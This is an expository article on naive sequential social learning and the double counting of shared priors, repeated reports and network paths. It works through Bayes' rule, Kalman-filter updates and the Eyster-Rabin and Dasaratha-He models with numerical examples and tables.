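# Naive sequential social learning and the double counting of information

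## Evidence, prior belief and the estimate an agent passes on

In sequential social learning, agents take turns forming beliefs about an unknown fact. Each agent uses what earlier agents reported or did and, in many models, an observation of her own. Economists model this process to study markets and other settings in which people watch each other, and engineers use closely related mathematics to combine readings from several sensors. The learning is naive when an agent treats others' reports as independent evidence and ignores what those reports already contain. Depending on what the reports contain, she may then give one observation, or one shared prior belief, more weight than it deserves, an error called double counting.

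Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, set up 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain received media articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, a common and controversial antibacterial agent, and then talked about it with the second person, who talked with the third, and so on. In one typical chain the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the second position and three reached the last, all three in distorted form. Later speakers added seven new pieces, two of which reached the end. Speakers passed on their judgement of the risk more reliably than the facts. People who thought triclosan dangerous tended to drop the reassuring statements and strengthen the alarming ones, though the correlation was modest (0.25), and listeners shifted their judgement towards the slant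 of what they heard (0.55).

The judgement a speaker passes on reflects both the evidence and what the speaker thought beforehand. Bayes' rule describes how the two should combine. It has one convenient form for claims that are true or false and another for quantities.

### A yes-or-no claim

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. An agent holds prior odds before the newest evidence and posterior odds after it. Bayes' rule connects them:

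posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Turing (2015) gives a worked example in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a codebreaking paper that Alan Turing wrote during the Second World War and that became public only decades later. In his admittedly invented statistics, one man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds that a particular dead man died of it are 1 to 4. The man died in his bed, as do 2/3 of heart-failure victims and 1/4 of other men, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8/3. His father died of heart failure (2/5 against 1/6, a ratio of 12/5), and his bedroom was on the ground floor (1/2 against 1/20, a ratio of 10). The three ratios multiply to 64, so the posterior odds are 64/4, or 16 to 1.

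Logarithms turn products into sums, so the log-odds add. Turing counted in decibans. Adding one deciban multiplies the odds by the tenth root of ten, or about 1.26. The three facts are worth 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans, and the prior odds are worth about −6. The total is 12.1 decibans, which is again roughly 16 to 1.

The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the man died of heart failure, learning one of the facts does not change the probability of the others. If the third item had been a neighbour repeating the doctor's remark that the man died in bed, its likelihood ratio given the first item would have been 1, however informative it would have been alone. Turing accepted small violations of this condition. In an attack on a cipher, he multiplied the factors for successive letters while noting that assuming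 they were independent was "not quite correct, but is a useful approximation".

Pieces of evidence can be conditionally independent and still be correlated. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the economic literature, describes a standard model in which the state, the unknown fact that everyone wants to learn, is high or low with equal probability. Each agent receives a private signal, a noisy observation that matches the state with some probability above one half, say 0.7. An outsider who has seen no signals gives the next agent a 0.5 chance of a high signal. After seeing one high signal, he should raise this to 0.58, because the high state is now more likely. The signals are correlated only through the state, so each high signal multiplies the odds of the high state by 7/3, each low signal multiplies them by 3/7, and only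 the difference between the number of high and low signals matters.

### A quantity

When the unknown is a number, such as a temperature or a growth rate, and the errors are Gaussian (they follow the bell curve), it is easiest to work with precision, which is one divided by the variance. Krishnamurthy and Rojas (2024), in *Slow Convergence of Interacting Kalman Filters in Word-of-Mouth Social Learning*, write the update in this way:

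posterior precision = prior precision + observation precision

gain = observation precision / posterior precision

posterior mean = (1 − gain) × prior mean + gain × observation

The gain is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to new evidence, and the rest goes to her prior mean. For example, if her prior has mean 0 and precision 1, and she observes 10 with precision 1, then her posterior precision is 2, her gain is 1/2, and her posterior mean is 5.

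This sum treats the prior like an observation. Someone with no prior opinion who took two readings, 0 and 10, each with precision 1, would also end at 5 with precision 2. A listener who hears only the result cannot tell whether it came from two readings or from a prior and one reading, although the first case has twice as much evidence from the world. This ambiguity causes much of the trouble with passing estimates along a chain.

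The gain depends only on the precisions, so an agent who knows how precise her colleague's instrument is, and how sure the colleague was beforehand, can compute the colleague's gain without seeing the reading. Da Col, Rojas and Krishnamurthy (2025) rely on this in *On Word-of-Mouth and Private-Prior Sequential Social Learning* when they assume that every agent knows everyone else's gain.

The same arithmetic applies to combining readings from two instruments. Pei, Fussell and colleagues (2017), in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, imagine two thermometers of different design on one processor core. If their errors are uncorrelated, each reading should be weighted in proportion to its precision, so precisions of 1 and 4 give weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The less precise thermometer still gets some weight, contrary to the intuition that one should just read the better one. These weights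 give the lowest variance of any weighted average of the two readings, whatever the shape of the error distributions, provided that the variances are known and the errors are uncorrelated.

Suppose the agent whose estimate is 5 with precision 2 makes a second, independent observation of 4, again with precision 1. Her old posterior serves as her new prior. The gain is 1/3 and the new mean is 5 + (4 − 5)/3, or about 4.67, with precision 3. Averaging 0, 10 and 4 all at once gives the same mean. Pei and colleagues prove in general that updating a running estimate item by item gives the same result as storing all the readings and combining them at the end. A Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán invented in 1960, repeats this update over time. If the state moves between observations, the filter first uses a model of the movement to carry the old mean and variance forward, and then applies the update.

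Moussaïd and colleagues used an equation of the same form for the listeners in their chains, who moved about 45% of the way from their earlier judgement towards the slant of the message. They estimated this fraction from behaviour, not from precisions, so it doesn't show whether people moved the right distance.

### What an agent may reveal

An agent who has updated her belief can let others know about it in several ways, which leave the receiver with very different amounts of work. In the heart-failure case they look like this:

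| The sender reveals | Example | What the receiver needs to make use of it |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | Died in bed; father died of heart failure; ground-floor bedroom | A view of how probable each fact is under either cause of death |
| Its likelihood ratio | 64 | Trust in the sender's calculation, and evidence of her own that does not overlap |
| Her posterior | Odds of 16 to 1 | The above, plus the sender's prior odds |
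| Only an action | She enters heart failure in the register | The above, plus the odds at which the sender would act |

A receiver with prior odds of 1 to 9 who hears a likelihood ratio of 64 can multiply the two to get posterior odds of about 7 to 1. This is why Salamon and Rayhawk, in *Old OB repost*, recommend likelihood ratios for ordinary conversation. If the receiver instead hears the sender's posterior odds of 16 to 1, she first has to divide by the sender's prior odds to recover the likelihood ratio. When the agents are estimating a quantity, "I observed 10, with precision 1" corresponds to the likelihood ratio, and "I now estimate 5, with precision 2" is the posterior.

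How much an agent's action reveals about her belief depends on which actions are available. In one variant from Bikhchandani and colleagues, the state is 0 or 1, each signal is correct with probability 0.7, and an agent picks a number and loses the square of its distance from the state. If she can pick any number between 0 and 1, her best choice is her posterior probability that the state is 1, so observers can learn her posterior from her action. If she can pick only 0 or 1, the first agent follows her signal, and observers can still infer it. But adding an option can make actions less informative. If 1/2 is also allowed, the first agent picks it whatever her signal, because its expected loss is 0.25 rather than 0.3, and observers learn nothing from her choice.

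### The pooled benchmark

Distortion in an estimate is measured throughout against the posterior of someone who starts from the prior and counts every signal once. For a claim, the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio of each signal. For a quantity, the posterior precision is the prior precision plus the precision of each signal, and the posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the signals, weighted by precision. If the agents hold different priors, each agent's benchmark uses her own prior. Bikhchandani and colleagues use the same benchmark when they let agents see all earlier signals, and they find that the shared belief comes arbitrarily close to the truth as the signals accumulate.

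Agents who exchange only posteriors can sometimes reach the belief they would form by pooling their information. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that two agents with a common prior and finitely many possible observations always come to agree if they keep telling each other their posteriors and revising them. The belief they agree on can differ from the one they would form by pooling their information, but the paper shows that such cases are rare. For example, suppose two people each look at a different fair coin and estimate the probability that the coins match. Each reports one half whatever she sees, so neither learns anything from the other, although the two observations together would show whether the coins match.

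The coins are not conditionally independent, because if they match, one determines the other. When signals are conditionally independent and the prior is common knowledge, a careful listener can recover the sender's likelihood ratio from a single posterior about a yes-or-no claim, and so reach the benchmark. Under these conditions a posterior is an adequate report as long as the receiver extracts the likelihood ratio from it, which a naive agent does not do.

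### The chain

The simplest setting in which this matters is a line of agents. In Da Col and colleagues' version, the first agent observes the state with some noise, updates her prior and passes her estimate to the second. The second sees only that estimate, with relay noise (random error added between one agent and the next), forms her own estimate and passes it on. The state stays fixed until the last agent has finished, and then the next round begins. Da Col and colleagues give the example of a firm in which a junior worker measures something and sends a recommendation through more senior colleagues to management. In other chains, including those in the economic literature on cascades, every agent receives her own signal as well as learning from her predecessors.

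In the firm, only the junior worker observes the world directly. If she and everyone above her start with a prior of mean 0 and precision 1, and she observes 10 with precision 1, the benchmark for the first round is 5 with precision 2, however many managers the report passes through. Relay noise can make a manager less certain than that, but no manager has grounds to be more certain.

People could avoid the problem by forwarding their evidence, but mostly they don't. A conclusion is much shorter and, as the running estimate shows, its holder can use it in place of the evidence. People also drop information less deliberately. *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) recounts how the executive summary of the 2002 American intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons omitted several of the estimate's qualifiers. The paper also reports online experiments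 with more than 5,000 participants. Some heard a one-minute economic forecast and were paid to pass it on faithfully in a voice message, while others listened to either the original forecasts or the retold versions. Retelling reduced listeners' sensitivity to a forecast's direction by 34% and their sensitivity to its reliability by 91%. A later version of the paper, *The transmission of reliable and unreliable information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2026), puts the loss for reliability at more than twice the loss for direction. In the terms used above, the next person receives the mean but little of the precision, and so has to guess the gain.

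The speakers could say how reliable the forecast was when asked, and they rated its reliability as at least as important as the forecast itself. But the reliability did not come to mind while they were talking. When the experimenters put a reminder on the recording screen, the difference in loss disappeared.

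## What double counting is and when a chain produces it

A receiver who hears both a mean and its precision can still misuse them. She double counts when three conditions hold together:

- The report contains something she already has, either a prior belief or an observation.
- She does not take that part out.
- She combines the report with what she has as if the two were independent.

The receiver then gives the shared part too much weight. If any one of the conditions fails, she does not make this error. When a report has no overlap with what she knows, it is independent, so adding the precisions is correct. In the model of Da Col and colleagues, each agent removes her prior from her estimate before sending it, so the next agent can safely add her own. And a receiver who realises that a report already covers everything she knows can replace her estimate with it instead of adding the two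 together.

In *Bayesian data fusion with shared priors*, Wu, Imbiriba and colleagues (2022) prefer the name "multiple counting" to "double counting" because the same item can be counted many times. Sensor network engineers also call it "data incest".

Hamdi and Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks*, write that double counting causes biased estimates and overconfidence. Overconfidence can occur without bias. In an example from Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, an agent receives a copy of her own estimate and combines it with the original as if the two were independent. The mean doesn't change, but she reports half the variance, although she has learned nothing.

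Double counting changes the mean only if some items are counted more often than others. If the prior and every observation were each counted exactly twice, all the weights would double, the average would stay the same, and only the claimed precision would be wrong.

Overconfidence harms later estimates even when the current mean is right, because the precision an agent claims determines the gain, or weight, she gives new evidence. An agent whose true precision is 2 should give a new observation of precision 1 a gain of 1/3, but if she believes her precision is 10, she gives it only 1/11. Li therefore regards an overconfident estimate as worse than an underconfident one, which later evidence can still improve.

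### A shared prior

In the firm where only the junior worker observes the world, she and everyone above her share a prior with mean 0 and precision 1. After observing 10, she reports 5 with precision 2. If there is no relay noise, each later agent should accept that report unchanged.

A naive second agent instead treats the report as independent of her prior and combines them:

precision = 1 + 2 = 3

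mean = (1 × 0 + 2 × 5) / 3 = 10/3

The third agent does the same with the new report and gets a mean of (1 × 0 + 3 × 10/3) / 4 = 2.5, with precision 4. Each step raises the precision by 1, but the mean multiplied by the precision stays at 10 because the prior mean is 0. Agent n therefore holds a mean of 10/(n + 1) and claims a precision of n + 1.

We can compare this with her actual precision, which is one divided by the average squared error of her estimate. Her mean is the original observation divided by n + 1. If the state is drawn from the prior distribution, the average squared error is (n² + 1)/(n + 1)².

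| Agent | Mean | Claimed precision | Actual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 1.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 1.22 |

In this example, the ninth agent's mean is 1, which is more than twelve of her claimed standard deviations from the correct value of 5. As the chain grows, the actual precision falls towards 1, the precision of the prior alone. So a long chain loses nearly all of the information in the observation, and its last members are the most confident.

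The ninth agent's arithmetic would be right if each of the nine agents had based her prior on a separate observation of 0. There would then be nine independent readings of 0 and one of 10, and the correct estimate would be 1 with precision 10. She cannot tell from the numbers she receives whether the observations were separate, so she has to know where her colleagues' priors came from.

Wu and colleagues study the same error in a setting where M agents with a common prior all send their posteriors to one central point. Multiplying the posteriors counts the prior M times. In the Gaussian case, this makes the claimed precision too high by M − 1 times the precision of the prior. Likewise, agent n in the chain claims a precision that is too high by n − 1 times that of the prior. The error therefore matters most when there are many agents or the prior is strong. If the prior in the firm had a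 precision of only 0.01, the first agent would report 9.9 and the tenth would still hold 9.1, with a claimed precision of 1.10 instead of the correct 1.01.

For a yes-or-no claim, a single number expresses both the estimate and the confidence in it, and the effect looks different. In Turing's heart-failure case, the prior odds were 1 to 4, the likelihood ratio was 64, and the posterior odds were 16 to 1. Suppose a colleague with the same prior mistakes the 16 for a likelihood ratio. She multiplies it by her prior odds and gets 4 to 1. If others repeat the mistake, the next person gets even odds, and the one after that gets 1 to 4, as if nobody had looked at the evidence. The fifth person gets 1 to 16, so strong evidence for heart failure has left him more doubtful than he started. The people in the middle of this chain are less confident than they should be, so double counting does not always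 push a probability towards 0 or 1.

Counting the prior more than once does no harm if the prior odds are even, because each repetition multiplies the odds by 1. The standard economic model starts with both states equally likely, so any double counting there is of signals, not the prior.

### Repeated reports from one sender

Double counting can also occur when nobody has a prior. Suppose agent 1 makes ten independent observations of a fixed quantity, each with variance 1. After observation t, she sends agent 2 the average of all her observations so far, Aₜ. This average has precision t, which she states correctly. Agent 2 treats the ten averages as independent evidence and weights each by its stated precision.

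claimed precision = 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55

mean = (1 × A₁ + 2 × A₂ + … + 10 × A₁₀) / 55

Each average multiplied by its precision is just the sum of the observations behind it. The first observation is in all ten of these sums, the second is in nine, and the last is in only one. Agent 2 therefore gives the first observation a weight of 10/55, the second 9/55, and the last 1/55, although all ten are equally good. Since the observations are independent and have variance 1, the variance of her mean is the sum of the squared weights:

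variance = (10² + 9² + … + 1²) / 55² = 385/3025 ≈ 0.127

This is an actual precision of about 7.9. Equal weights would have given 10, the best possible. Agent 2 claims a precision of 55, exactly seven times her actual precision. An interval she believes is 95% likely to contain the state is in fact 54% likely to contain it.

Double counting here distorts her confidence more than her estimate. With n observations in place of ten, her actual precision is 3n(n + 1)/(4n + 2), which never falls below three quarters of the best possible. But she overstates that precision by a factor of (2n + 1)/3, which grows without limit. After 100 reports, her estimate is about as accurate as the plain average of 75 observations, but she treats it as if it were as precise as the average of 5,050. Checking only the accuracy of her estimates would reveal little of this problem.

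Agent 2 could have avoided the error by using only the tenth report, which already averages all the observations. She would have had to know that the reports were cumulative. If agent 1 had averaged a new batch of observations for each report, ignoring the first nine would have wasted most of the evidence.

Engineers meet this problem when they connect one Kalman filter to another. *Cascaded Filtering Using the Sigma Point Transformation (Extended Version)* (2021) describes a common practice in which the second filter treats the first one's successive estimates as measurements. This violates the Kalman filter's assumption that each measurement is conditionally independent of the earlier ones given the state. Sending the raw measurements would avoid the problem, but *Adaptive Temporal Decorrelation of State Estimates* (2024) notes that this is often impractical with many sensors spread over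 a wide area. The paper proposes a method that removes the correlation between successive estimates and is designed to err towards too little confidence.

### A chain with no double counting

Agents can pass on posteriors without double counting. Suppose the first agent again reports 5 with precision 2, but the second now makes her own observation, 4, with precision 1. She replaces her original prior with the report and adds only her own observation. Her estimate becomes 4.67 with precision 3, the same as that of the single agent who made both observations herself earlier.

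A third agent takes this as her prior, observes 6, again with precision 1, and gets a mean of 5 with precision 4. The pooled benchmark is the average of the prior mean and the three observations, (0 + 10 + 4 + 6)/4, which is also 5 with precision 4. Each item is counted once, and passing the estimate from one agent to the next does not change the result.

Eyster and Rabin (2010) show in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* that when actions fully reveal beliefs, a rational agent combines only her own signal and her immediate predecessor's action. She ignores everyone earlier because that action already reflects all the earlier signals.

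This method works only if three things are true. The agent's predecessor must not already have heard about her signal. The predecessor must not have double counted, because an agent who adopts an estimate also adopts its errors. The agent's original prior must contain no information that the predecessor's prior lacked. If the second agent's prior had rested partly on an earlier observation of her own, she would have undercounted that observation by setting the prior aside.

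Relay noise, which is random error that enters the report on its way to her, can also make her overconfident. If she adopts the report at its stated precision, she ignores the added error, but she does not count anything twice.

The first report is the same in the firm and in this chain, 5 with precision 2. The receiver in the firm adds her old prior to it, while the receiver in this chain replaces her old prior with it.

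### Four routes to overlap

The same item can reach a receiver more than once by four routes.

| Route | What comes back | Smallest case |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prior | A belief that both agents started with | A sender and a receiver with the same prior |
| Repeated reports | The sender's earlier observations | One sender who reports twice |
| Several predecessors | An observation that one predecessor passed to another | Three agents, the last of whom hears from both of the others |
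| Loops | The receiver's own earlier report | Two agents who report to each other |

A shared prior can be about how the state changes rather than about the state itself. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) points out that agents who use the same model of those changes also have information in common. Two forecasters who assume the same growth trend will make the same mistake if the trend changes, even if they have never seen each other's data.

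One way double counting arises is when an agent in a line can see more than one predecessor's action. In Eyster and Rabin's account, the second agent's action reflects both her own signal and the first agent's. A naive third agent sees both actions, assumes each reflects only that agent's private signal, and so counts the first agent's signal twice.

For example, let each signal be correct with probability 0.7, and suppose that the first is high and the next two are low. The first agent reports a probability of 0.7 that the state is high. The second combines this with her own low signal and reports 0.5. Pooling all three signals would give 0.3, because one low signal cancels the high one and the other remains. The naive third agent instead adds the log-odds of the two reports to those of her own signal. The second report of 0.5 adds nothing to this sum, so her low signal only cancels the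 first agent's high one, and she ends at 0.5. The excess weight on early signals grows with each further agent who reasons this way.

Double counting can also occur when agents do not observe each other in a line. In *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful* (2013), Eyster and Rabin consider two people who each watch the same third person but not each other, and a fourth who watches all three. If each person has one signal, the three she watches hold beliefs based on one, two and two signals. If she is naive, she counts five signals, although the three people have only three between them. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) marks the naive formula, which multiplies together the beliefs of everyone the agent hears from, as wrong.

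Hamdi and Krishnamurthy illustrate a loop with restaurant reviews. One customer posts a poor rating, which influences a second customer to post another. The first customer returns, takes the second rating as confirmation of his opinion, and posts a third. When two of Li's estimators send a single estimate back and forth in this way, one of them calculates its precision as 13 times the original value after five messages.

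### Borderline cases

Agreement between two reports is a poor guide to whether they share information. Two independent thermometers may both read 10 because the temperature is close to 10, and both readings then deserve full weight.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) gives an example in which a claim starts at even odds and two reports, each correct with probability 0.7, both support it. The correct posterior is 0.70 if the second report is a copy of the first, and 0.845 if the two are conditionally independent. A receiver who sees only the reports cannot tell which case she is in, so no rule based on them alone can be right in both. The best compromise is halfway between the two values, which is wrong by about 0.07 either way. To do better, she needs to know something about where the reports came from.

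Two people who have read the same source fall between these cases. In Bara's model the source differs from the state by an error with variance σ², and each reader adds an independent reading error with variance ν². The reports of m readers then have a combined precision of

1 / (σ² + ν²/m)

Averaging the reports of more readers reduces the reading errors but not the error in the source. If both variances are 1, one report has a precision of 0.5, two together have 0.67, and ten have 0.91, and the precision can't exceed 1 however many readers there are. A naive receiver who hears ten reports claims a precision of 5 because she has double counted the source. Ignoring every report after the first would also be a mistake, since the second report adds a third as much precision as an independent one would.

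The formula can also be written in terms of ρ = σ²/(σ² + ν²), the correlation between two readers' errors. The m reports are worth m/(1 + ρ(m − 1)) independent ones. They are worth m if ρ is 0, and 1 if ρ is 1, when every report is an exact copy.

Bara tested these predictions by having a small language model read short memos about the revenue of fictional companies. When a receiver treated reports from a single memo as independent, her nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 94% of the time with one report but only 26% of the time with 32. When each of 16 reports came from a different memo, treating them as independent worked as well as accounting for their sources, so the number of reports did not cause the earlier drop in accuracy.

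When the model in the experiment read the same memo several times, it tended to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of about 0.72 between the reading errors. Readers who misread a source in the same way cannot correct each other, so the ceiling on their combined precision is even lower. With both variances at 1, a correlation of 0.72 would reduce the ceiling from 1 to 0.58.

Since later reports from one source are often worth something, the common advice to count each source once can overcorrect. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, constructed cases in which each of two sources issued three reports, and each report was correct with probability 0.65. They then calculated how much weight three agreeing reports from one source deserve, compared with a single independent report. The answer depends on the correlation between the reports' errors:

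| Correlation between reports from one source | Weight of three agreeing reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

Shao and colleagues also gave such cases to several language models, with and without an instruction to count each source once. When reports from the same source were conditionally independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their answers were further from the correct posterior than without it.

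Whether correlated signals count as double counting depends on the definition. Suppose a fault in the power supply makes two thermometers read high together. An agent who adds their precisions will be overconfident, and the mathematics is the same as for two readers of one source, with the effect of the fault in place of the source's error. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) includes this case in its definition, which requires only that the evidence behind two opinions be dependent. The three conditions given here exclude it, because neither reading contains anything that the agent already had from the other. The two cases also need different corrections. If an earlier belief has come back inside a report, an agent who knows what that belief was can subtract it. With the faulty power supply there is no earlier belief to subtract, so the agent has to estimate the correlation between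 the thermometers.

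## Agents who take every predecessor's estimate as independent evidence

When a naive third agent counts the first signal twice, the fourth agent inherits that error and adds her own. Eyster and Rabin (2010) model this process with an infinite sequence of agents. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each agent receives one private signal, sees the actions of everyone before her, and picks any number between 0 and 1. Her loss is the squared distance between that number and the state, so her action reveals her belief. The signals are conditionally independent and can have any strength, from nearly uninformative to nearly conclusive.

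Rational agents in this setting build only on their immediate predecessor's action, yet they lose no information and their beliefs converge to the truth. If naive agents fail here, the cause is their reasoning, because actions fully reveal beliefs and the signals are strong enough for agents to learn the truth.

The naive agents' only mistake is to suppose that every predecessor acted on a private signal alone. Eyster and Rabin treat this as a lapse of attention, in which people fail to think through how others use what they see, rather than an active belief that others ignore it. The naive agents understand that everyone shares the same public information, so they double count only private signals, unlike the managers in the firm, who counted their shared prior again at every step.

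### Weights that double

Let xₜ be the log-odds that agent t's signal would justify by itself, and let Lₜ be the log-odds she ends up with. The even prior contributes 0, so a naive agent adds her own signal to the log-odds of everyone before her:

L₁ = x₁

L₂ = L₁ + x₂ = x₁ + x₂

L₃ = L₁ + L₂ + x₃ = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃

L₄ = L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + x₄ = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄

L₅ = L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄ + x₅ = 8x₁ + 4x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ + x₅

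The second agent makes no error, because the first had nobody to watch. Let Sₜ be the sum of the log-odds that agent t sees. She adds her own signal, xₜ, and reports Sₜ + xₜ. The next agent sees this report and everything agent t saw, so her sum is 2Sₜ + xₜ. Each step therefore doubles the weight of every earlier signal and adds the newest signal once.

Signal j therefore counts 2^(t−j−1) times for agent t, and her own signal counts once. These weights add up to 2^(t−1). The first signal has a weight of 2^(t−2), which is exactly half of the total for every agent from the second onwards. (The introduction to Eyster and Rabin's paper prints 2^(t−1) for the first signal, twice the value that follows from their formula.)

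Suppose that in one run of the model every signal justifies a probability of 0.7 for one state or the other. If the first signal favours state 1 and all the later ones favour state 0, the first exactly balances the rest, however many there are. The hundredth agent reports 0.5, although 99 of the 100 signals favour state 0.

The error is worse if the first two signals favour state 1 and the rest favour state 0. The fifth agent's weights for state 1 then exceed those for state 0 by 8 + 4 − 2 − 1 − 1 = 8, so her odds on state 1 are (7/3)⁸, or about 879 to 1. Pooling the five signals would give state 1 a probability of 0.3. For the tenth agent the excess is 256, so she is almost certain of state 1, although pooling the ten signals would give it a probability of 0.006.

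### An endless line is worth three signals

Dasaratha and He (2020), in *Network structure and naive sequential learning*, calculate how often a line of such agents settles on the wrong state when signals are Gaussian. Each signal has mean 1 in one state and −1 in the other, with variance σ². The log-odds of a signal are 2/σ² times its value, so an agent favours the correct state whenever the weighted average of the signals has the correct sign.

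As the line grows, the shares of the total weight approach 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The variance of the weighted average is σ² times the sum of the squared shares:

1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3

The plain average of three independent signals also has a variance of σ²/3, so an agent at the far end of the line favours the correct state exactly as often as someone who has seen only three signals. If one signal favours the correct state 70% of the time, three together do so about 82% of the time. Ten would do so 95% of the time, and a hundred almost always would.

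The same calculation for a finite line shows how quickly extra agents stop helping. The last column gives the number of independent signals that would, on average, justify log-odds as large as the agent's.

| Agent | Signals received so far | Independent signals that would be equally accurate | Independent signals that would justify her confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
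| 3 | 3 | 2.67 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.91 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.98 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.00 | 512 |

Agents in a line lose far more accuracy than a receiver who hears a single sender repeat her running average. That receiver keeps at least three quarters of the best possible precision, because the weight on an old observation grows only in proportion to its age. In the line the weight grows exponentially, so almost nothing observed after the first few signals can change the outcome.

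### How often the line is confidently wrong

Eyster and Rabin simulated a different signal distribution, in which the probability density rises linearly towards the true state. The table gives their results when the true state is 1, so a belief of 0.05 or less is confident and wrong, and a belief above 0.95 is confident and right.

| Agent | Rational, confident and wrong | Naive, confident and wrong | Rational, confident and right | Naive, confident and right |
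|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.2% | 49% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 7.4% | 72% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 11.2% | 94% | 89% |

Naive agents become confident in the right answer sooner than rational ones do, but this advantage is gone by the tenth agent. By then, nearly all naive agents have made up their minds, and about one line in nine has settled on the wrong state. Eyster and Rabin write that it is easy to construct examples in which a line settles on the wrong state 49% of the time.

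No rational agent could be confidently wrong so often, whatever she observed. With an even prior, the probability that she comes to believe the false state with confidence q or more is at most (1 − q)/q. For q = 0.99 this is 1/99, or about 1%. The bound follows from Bayes' rule alone, because a rational agent who is 99% sure must be right 99 times for each time she is wrong. A line of rational agents can settle on the wrong action when actions and signals are both coarse, but then its members stay unsure.

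The beliefs of naive agents also move in a predictable direction. A rational agent's belief is her best forecast of what the next agent will believe. But if a naive agent leans towards state 1, the next agent will probably lean further, because he counts the same evidence again. Eyster and Rabin show that if beliefs stay between 90% and 99% for a long time, the favoured state is probably false. The log-odds would normally have doubled at each step, so only a steady run of opposing signals could have kept beliefs in that range.

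Overconfidence of this kind can make people worse off than if they had seen nobody, which never happens on average to rational agents. Under squared loss, an agent late in the simulated line has an average loss of about 1/9, since she is certain and wrong about one time in nine. Always picking 1/2 would give a loss of 1/4, so watching others still helps. If the loss is instead the fourth power of the distance, which weights large errors more heavily relative to small ones, her average loss is still about 1/9, but always picking 1/2 gives only 1/16. She would then do better to ignore all information, including her own signal.

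Naive agents can become certain of the wrong state even with an unlimited supply of private evidence. Eyster and Rabin consider three people who take turns forever and receive a new signal at each turn. Any of them could learn the state by ignoring the other two. Each remembers what went into her own past actions, so the weights on early signals grow somewhat more slowly, but those signals still dominate and can mislead all three.

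### Why beliefs always run to certainty

Eyster and Rabin also prove that naive beliefs converge to 0 or 1 with probability one, so a line never stays undecided. The sum of the log-odds that agent t sees equals 2^(t−1) multiplied by

x₁/2 + x₂/4 + … + xₜ₋₁/2^(t−1)

This weighted sum converges to a number V as the line grows, because the later terms are small enough. If V is positive, the log-odds grow without limit and beliefs go to 1, while a negative V sends beliefs to 0. The proof therefore has to show that V is not zero.

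Eyster and Rabin argued that the weighted sum can equal zero at only finitely many steps, so its limit cannot be zero. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”*, points out that this does not follow, since the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... never equals zero but tends to zero. She closes the gap by splitting V into the first agent's term and the sum of all the others. The two parts are independent and the first has a continuous distribution, so the probability that it exactly cancels the second is zero. She also replaces a probability inequality that Eyster and Rabin misapplied in an earlier step, and their conclusion still holds.

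Naive agents can become certain even when they choose between only two actions. *Learning to Unlearn* (2025) applies the naive rule to this case. The agents' log-odds keep moving with each further action, even after everyone has started copying, when rational log-odds would stop.

Naive agents do not double count information when each sees only her immediate predecessor. An agent still misunderstands where her predecessor's belief came from, but she reads the belief itself correctly and has no earlier report to add to it. Each signal therefore counts once, and the agents behave exactly as rational ones would.

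### Counting paths through a network

Most people see more than one predecessor but far from all of them. Dasaratha and He let each agent i place a weight Mᵢⱼ, between 0 and 1, on the log-odds of each predecessor j. A weight of 0 means that she does not see j or pays no attention to him, and a weight of 1 gives Eyster and Rabin's rule. A weight in between suits an agent who is naive and also thinks that j's signal is less precise than it is. Her log-odds are

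Lᵢ = xᵢ + the sum of MᵢⱼLⱼ over all predecessors j

Repeatedly replacing each Lⱼ with its own formula expresses Lᵢ in terms of signals alone. If all weights are 0 or 1, j's signal counts once for every path by which it can reach i. When everyone sees everyone before them, the first signal reaches the fourth agent by four paths: directly, through the second agent, through the third, and through the second and then the third. It therefore has a weight of 4 in the formula for L₄. If some weights are between 0 and 1, each path counts for the product of the weights along it.

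Dasaratha and He define the influence of agent j on agent n as the share of all paths from n, weighted in this way, that end at j. Provided that late agents keep at least an indirect connection to early ones, naive agents learn the state if and only if each agent's influence on later agents shrinks to zero. The errors in the signals then average out. But if someone's influence stays above, say, 10%, there is always some chance that this person received a signal so strong and so misleading that it outweighs all the rest.

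Few networks meet this condition. It fails if, for all but finitely many agents, the weights an agent places on her predecessors add up to more than 1 by at least some fixed margin. In a network where every link has weight 1, it therefore fails if every agent after some point sees at least two predecessors.

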